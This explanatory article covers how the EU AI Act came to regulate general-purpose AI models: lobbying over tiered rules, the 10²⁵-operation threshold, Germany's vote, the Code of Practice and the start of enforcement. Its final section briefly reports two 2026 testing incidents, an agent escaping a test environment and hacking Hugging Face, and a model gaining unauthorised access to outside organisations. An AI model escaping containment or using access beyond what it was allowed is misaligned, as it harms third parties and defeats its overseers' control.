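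Hacker cited this analysis at the press briefing. He put the cost of developing a top model at about €60 million and the cost of compliance at around 1% of that, or €600,000. A provider that passed the whole amount on to 1,000 business customers would charge each of them €600. Hacker thought that Aleph Alpha and Mistral could afford to comply too. But much of the compliance cost is staff time that does not shrink with the model, so the burden would be heavier for a company with a cheaper model and fewer customers.

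*Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) found that companies struggled less with the AI Act itself than with overlapping EU laws, for example where the Act overlaps with rules for medical devices, machinery or financial services. The study also lists gaps in responsibility and the transfer of liability as problems between providers and downstream companies, similar to those the letter had warned about.

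### Support from small businesses and data protection authorities

Some business groups shared the experts' concern about downstream companies. In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, published just before the December trilogue, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance argued that large providers would shift responsibility for compliance onto small companies unless the law stopped them. The alliance wanted outside bodies to assess the models of dominant providers, which is stricter than a duty to publish model cards. But it welcomed deregulation for start-ups and medium-sized companies that make their own models. The Centre for Future Generations counted the alliance's 45,000 member companies as supporters of model rules without mentioning this exemption.

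More surprising support for the argument comes from the German AI Association, which agreed with the three governments that the Act should focus on applications. It predicted that if downstream companies did not get the documentation they needed, some would avoid the technology and others would choose providers rich enough to cover their customers' legal claims. An exemption meant to help European model makers could therefore have driven away their customers and strengthened the largest providers, which is close to van der Aalst's fear of a single dominant model.

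On 29 November, the day after the letter, Germany's federal and state data protection authorities issued a joint statement opposing the removal of foundation models from the Act and reliance on self-regulation, Table.Media reported. They argued that legal uncertainty would unsettle citizens and companies, and that the Act should set requirements for everyone involved, including manufacturers. As supervisors, they had no commercial stake in the models, and their argument does not depend on the disputed cost estimates. A company can plan for a legal duty, even an expensive one, more easily than for a code of conduct that might lead to sanctions years later.

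## What did the AI Act adopt, and how does it compare with what KIRA asked for?

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after more than 37 hours of talks, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024. It places binding duties on all providers of general-purpose AI models, its name for foundation models, and stricter ones on providers whose models pose a systemic risk. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes of practice instead of legal duties, but the Act includes both.

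### The duties in Articles 51 to 56

Bommasani, Hau and colleagues counted 25 requirements for general-purpose models in the Act in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, published the day the law entered into force. The four researchers work at the Stanford centre that had proposed its own two-tier scheme in December 2023. Most of the requirements are for providers to give information to the authorities or to downstream companies, often the same information to both. Every provider must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from many of these duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

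Providers of models with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model against theft and other security breaches

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official online text of that provision, a model enters the strict tier if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high impact capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. It can also change the threshold without a new law. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the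 threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the same notification that its model does not belong in the strict tier.

Following a code of practice is voluntary, but a provider may use one to show that it meets the Act's binding duties. If it follows neither an approved code nor a European technical standard, it must show the Commission that it has another adequate way of complying, according to the legal text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

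### Working out whether a model crosses the threshold

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 has two parts. To predict the next token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For Llama 3.1 405B this gives

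6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

or nearly four times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same training data would need about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations and stay below it. So would a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, if its developer stopped after about 4 trillion tokens.

The rule only approximates the compute used in the main training run, while the Act counts all the compute that goes into training. The difference doesn't matter for Llama 3.1 405B, but it could for a model close to the threshold.

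Anyone can download this model, but it is too large to qualify for the exemption for open-source models. Björn Ommer, a computer scientist at LMU Munich, said at a press briefing in January 2024 that open models make the technology more transparent, but that people can also use a very powerful one for dangerous purposes (Science Media Center Germany's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024)). The Act gives priority to the concern about dangerous uses once a model poses a systemic risk.

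### KIRA's demands and the final law

The table compares the law with the demands in KIRA's lobby register entry and, on scope, with Privitera's interview in November 2023.

| | KIRA and Privitera | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding duties | Binding duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Transparency | Required | Required of all providers, mostly towards authorities and downstream companies |
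| Evaluation | Required | Required only for models with systemic risk |
| Responsibility | Providers, not only users | Providers |
| Scope | General-purpose AI, with strict rules limited to the strongest models | All general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations or by decision of the Commission |

The law closely matches KIRA's entry, though KIRA already knew the result when it wrote it. The law falls well short of the TIME essay, in which Privitera and Bengio had supported licensing, compute monitoring and external red-teaming. Providers do not need a licence to release a model, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model only after finding a problem. The duty to notify is a modest form of compute monitoring, since it relies on companies to report themselves. Bommasani and colleagues found no right of access for independent auditors and no system for users or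 other outsiders to report harm.

They also compared the law with the European Parliament's draft of June 2023. Parliament wanted the same duties for every provider but lower fines, of up to 2% of turnover or €10 million. It also wanted more information made public. The final law requires providers to publish only one document about a general-purpose model, the summary of its training data. Even the three governments' plan would have required more disclosure, by making every provider publish a model card.

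### Does the strict tier cover only a few, mostly American companies?

Supporters of the tiered approach expected the strict duties to reach only a small number of companies, most of them American. In August 2024 this was largely correct. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, Bommasani and colleagues listed eight models from seven developers above the threshold:

- Google: Gemini 1.0 Ultra
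- Meta: Llama 3.1 405B
- OpenAI: GPT-4
- Nvidia: Nemotron-4 340B
- Inflection: Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5
- ByteDance: MegaScale
- Mistral: Mistral Large

Five of the seven are American, ByteDance is Chinese and Mistral is French. Mistral's place on the list weakens one of the arguments for tiers. Mistral feared in 2023 that regulation would hold it back against American competitors, and within a year it had a model in the strict tier. Aleph Alpha, the German company with similar fears, had no model in that tier.

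The list is now too short. It includes none of Anthropic's Claude models, for example, which are among the most capable in 2026. Any newer total also depends on estimates, because outsiders often have to work out a model's training compute themselves. For *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, Epoch AI first reviewed the releases of companies with enough hardware to train such models: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It then searched test results for lesser-known models that performed at least as well as the weakest model known to have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Six of the seven companies it examined most closely are American.

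The number of developers will probably grow more slowly than the number of models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model at the threshold of 10²⁵ operations at tens of millions of euros. That excludes most start-ups, though not a well-funded one like Mistral. But each company above the threshold can release several models a year, and training at that scale becomes cheaper as hardware improves.

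### How Germany came to approve the text

The governments still had to approve the deal, and KIRA urged the German government to vote for it. According to Mangin's *Artificial intelligence*, France and Germany said in mid-January 2024 that they wanted to return to the question of general-purpose AI because they feared that strict rules would harm their leading AI companies. Other governments complained of inconsistencies that could cause legal uncertainty.

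The main opponent in Berlin was the digital minister, Volker Wissing of the liberal FDP. The economics and justice ministries jointly led the negotiations. Table.Media reported that on 30 January Wissing gave up his opposition and the two ministries announced that Germany would vote yes. Wissing called the result an acceptable compromise and said he had achieved improvements for small and medium-sized companies. But Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU: Member states unanimously approve AI Act*, writes that Wissing was isolated within the coalition and had to drop his reservations. A source told Agence Europe that the text changed little in the final days.

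German industry had also become less hostile since November, when the KI Bundesverband (the German AI Association) and Bitkom both opposed the strict tier. On 26 January, the KI Bundesverband (2024) still criticised parts of the Act, especially its definition of AI, but asked whether the law's failure might do more damage than passing it, since the European elections and the formation of a new Commission could leave companies uncertain for months. Four days later, Bitkom (2024) said that German approval could improve the legal certainty companies urgently needed.

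On 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 governments approved the text. Germany's decision mattered because blocking a law in the Council requires at least four governments, representing more than 35% of the EU's population, to refuse to support it. IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act* names France, Austria, Germany and Italy as the countries with reservations. Together they have nearly half the EU's population and could have stopped the Act. Without Germany, the other three have about 30% and would have needed more allies.

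### Did the advocacy change the outcome?

Binding rules had powerful supporters before Privitera spoke to Table.Media. Parliament had voted for them in June 2023. The Commission's compromise of 19 November already had two tiers and a compute test. It came five days before the interview and nine days before the experts' letter, so neither can have been the source of those ideas in the talks. The compromise contained no sanctions, but the final law does. Parliament most likely caused that change, because its own draft included fines and it had a vote on the text.

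Other campaigners wanted similar things, including the Future of Life Institute, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance and Germany's data protection authorities. Even if outside pressure helped persuade the German government, it would be hard to say how much of that pressure came from a think tank as small as KIRA.

KIRA's entry in the Lobbyregister contains nothing that could show KIRA influenced the AI Act, such as minutes of a meeting, a draft with wording that later appeared in the law, or an official's account. For its two later projects, KIRA filed the papers it had sent and named the ministries that received them. The lack of such papers for the Act does not prove that KIRA had no contact with the government over it, because KIRA registered this work only in April 2024, after the vote.

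Coalition politics and the fear of a long delay are enough to explain Germany's decision. KIRA may have strengthened the case of officials who already favoured the text, but there is no good evidence that it changed the result.

The German government claimed influence in the opposite direction. The economics ministry, the BMWK (2024), credited the government's advocacy with keeping the duties for general-purpose models limited and as simple as possible. It also listed as an achievement that the Act regulates products, "not research and development activities", a point that became important in 2026.

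### The Code of Practice

Privitera's influence on the rules is easier to trace after the law passed. According to AIDAQ, he served as a vice-chair for the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which gave him a direct part in writing it. He shared that work with others, so the chapter is not a record of his own views. The Commission published the Code in July 2025, shortly before the duties began to apply on 2 August.

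The chapter turns the Act's general duties for the strict tier into procedures. For example, a provider assessing its model's risks has to consider how autonomously the model can act and how people might use it in AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human help. The European Commission cites these parts of the Code to explain how the Act applies to agents even though it has no separate category for them.

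Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. It has until 2 August 2027 to do so for Llama 3.1 405B, because that is the Act's deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

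At the January 2024 briefing, Philipp Hacker, the law professor who had defended rules for models in December 2023, objected to a similar grace period in the draft text. He argued that it favoured companies already on the market, but he considered the rules for foundation models narrow and fairly proportionate overall.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, took effect in July 2026. Its main delays are to the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

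The rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. While the EU was still negotiating the Omnibus package, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the proposed delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over these models. The official text of Article 51 after the Omnibus shows no amendment. The threshold is therefore still 10²⁵ operations, although German industry has asked for different thresholds.

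In 2023 the three governments accepted rules for applications but rejected them for models. Yet by late 2026 the EU was enforcing its rules for models, while most of the duties for high-risk applications had not begun.

### Enforcement and the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties of model providers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce risks, impose fines, and restrict or recall a model. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal talks with providers as the first choice, with the formal powers available if talks are not enough.

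The AI Office has limited staff for this. Soares reports 145 employees, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for active enforcement, argued that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Her argument is close to Privitera's case for limiting strict rules to those models, but hers rests on a shortage of supervisors.

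The first cases arose from two incidents in the summer of 2026. An agent running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Drawing on a Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the office's requests to providers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The office is asking about external evaluation even though the Act gives independent auditors no right of access.

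Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts these tests beyond the Commission's powers. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before release, the limit the German government had welcomed in 2024. But Article 55, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the Commission's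 plans told Bloomberg that the incidents, both of which happened during tests, could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, the strict duties could bind a provider only once its model is on the market.
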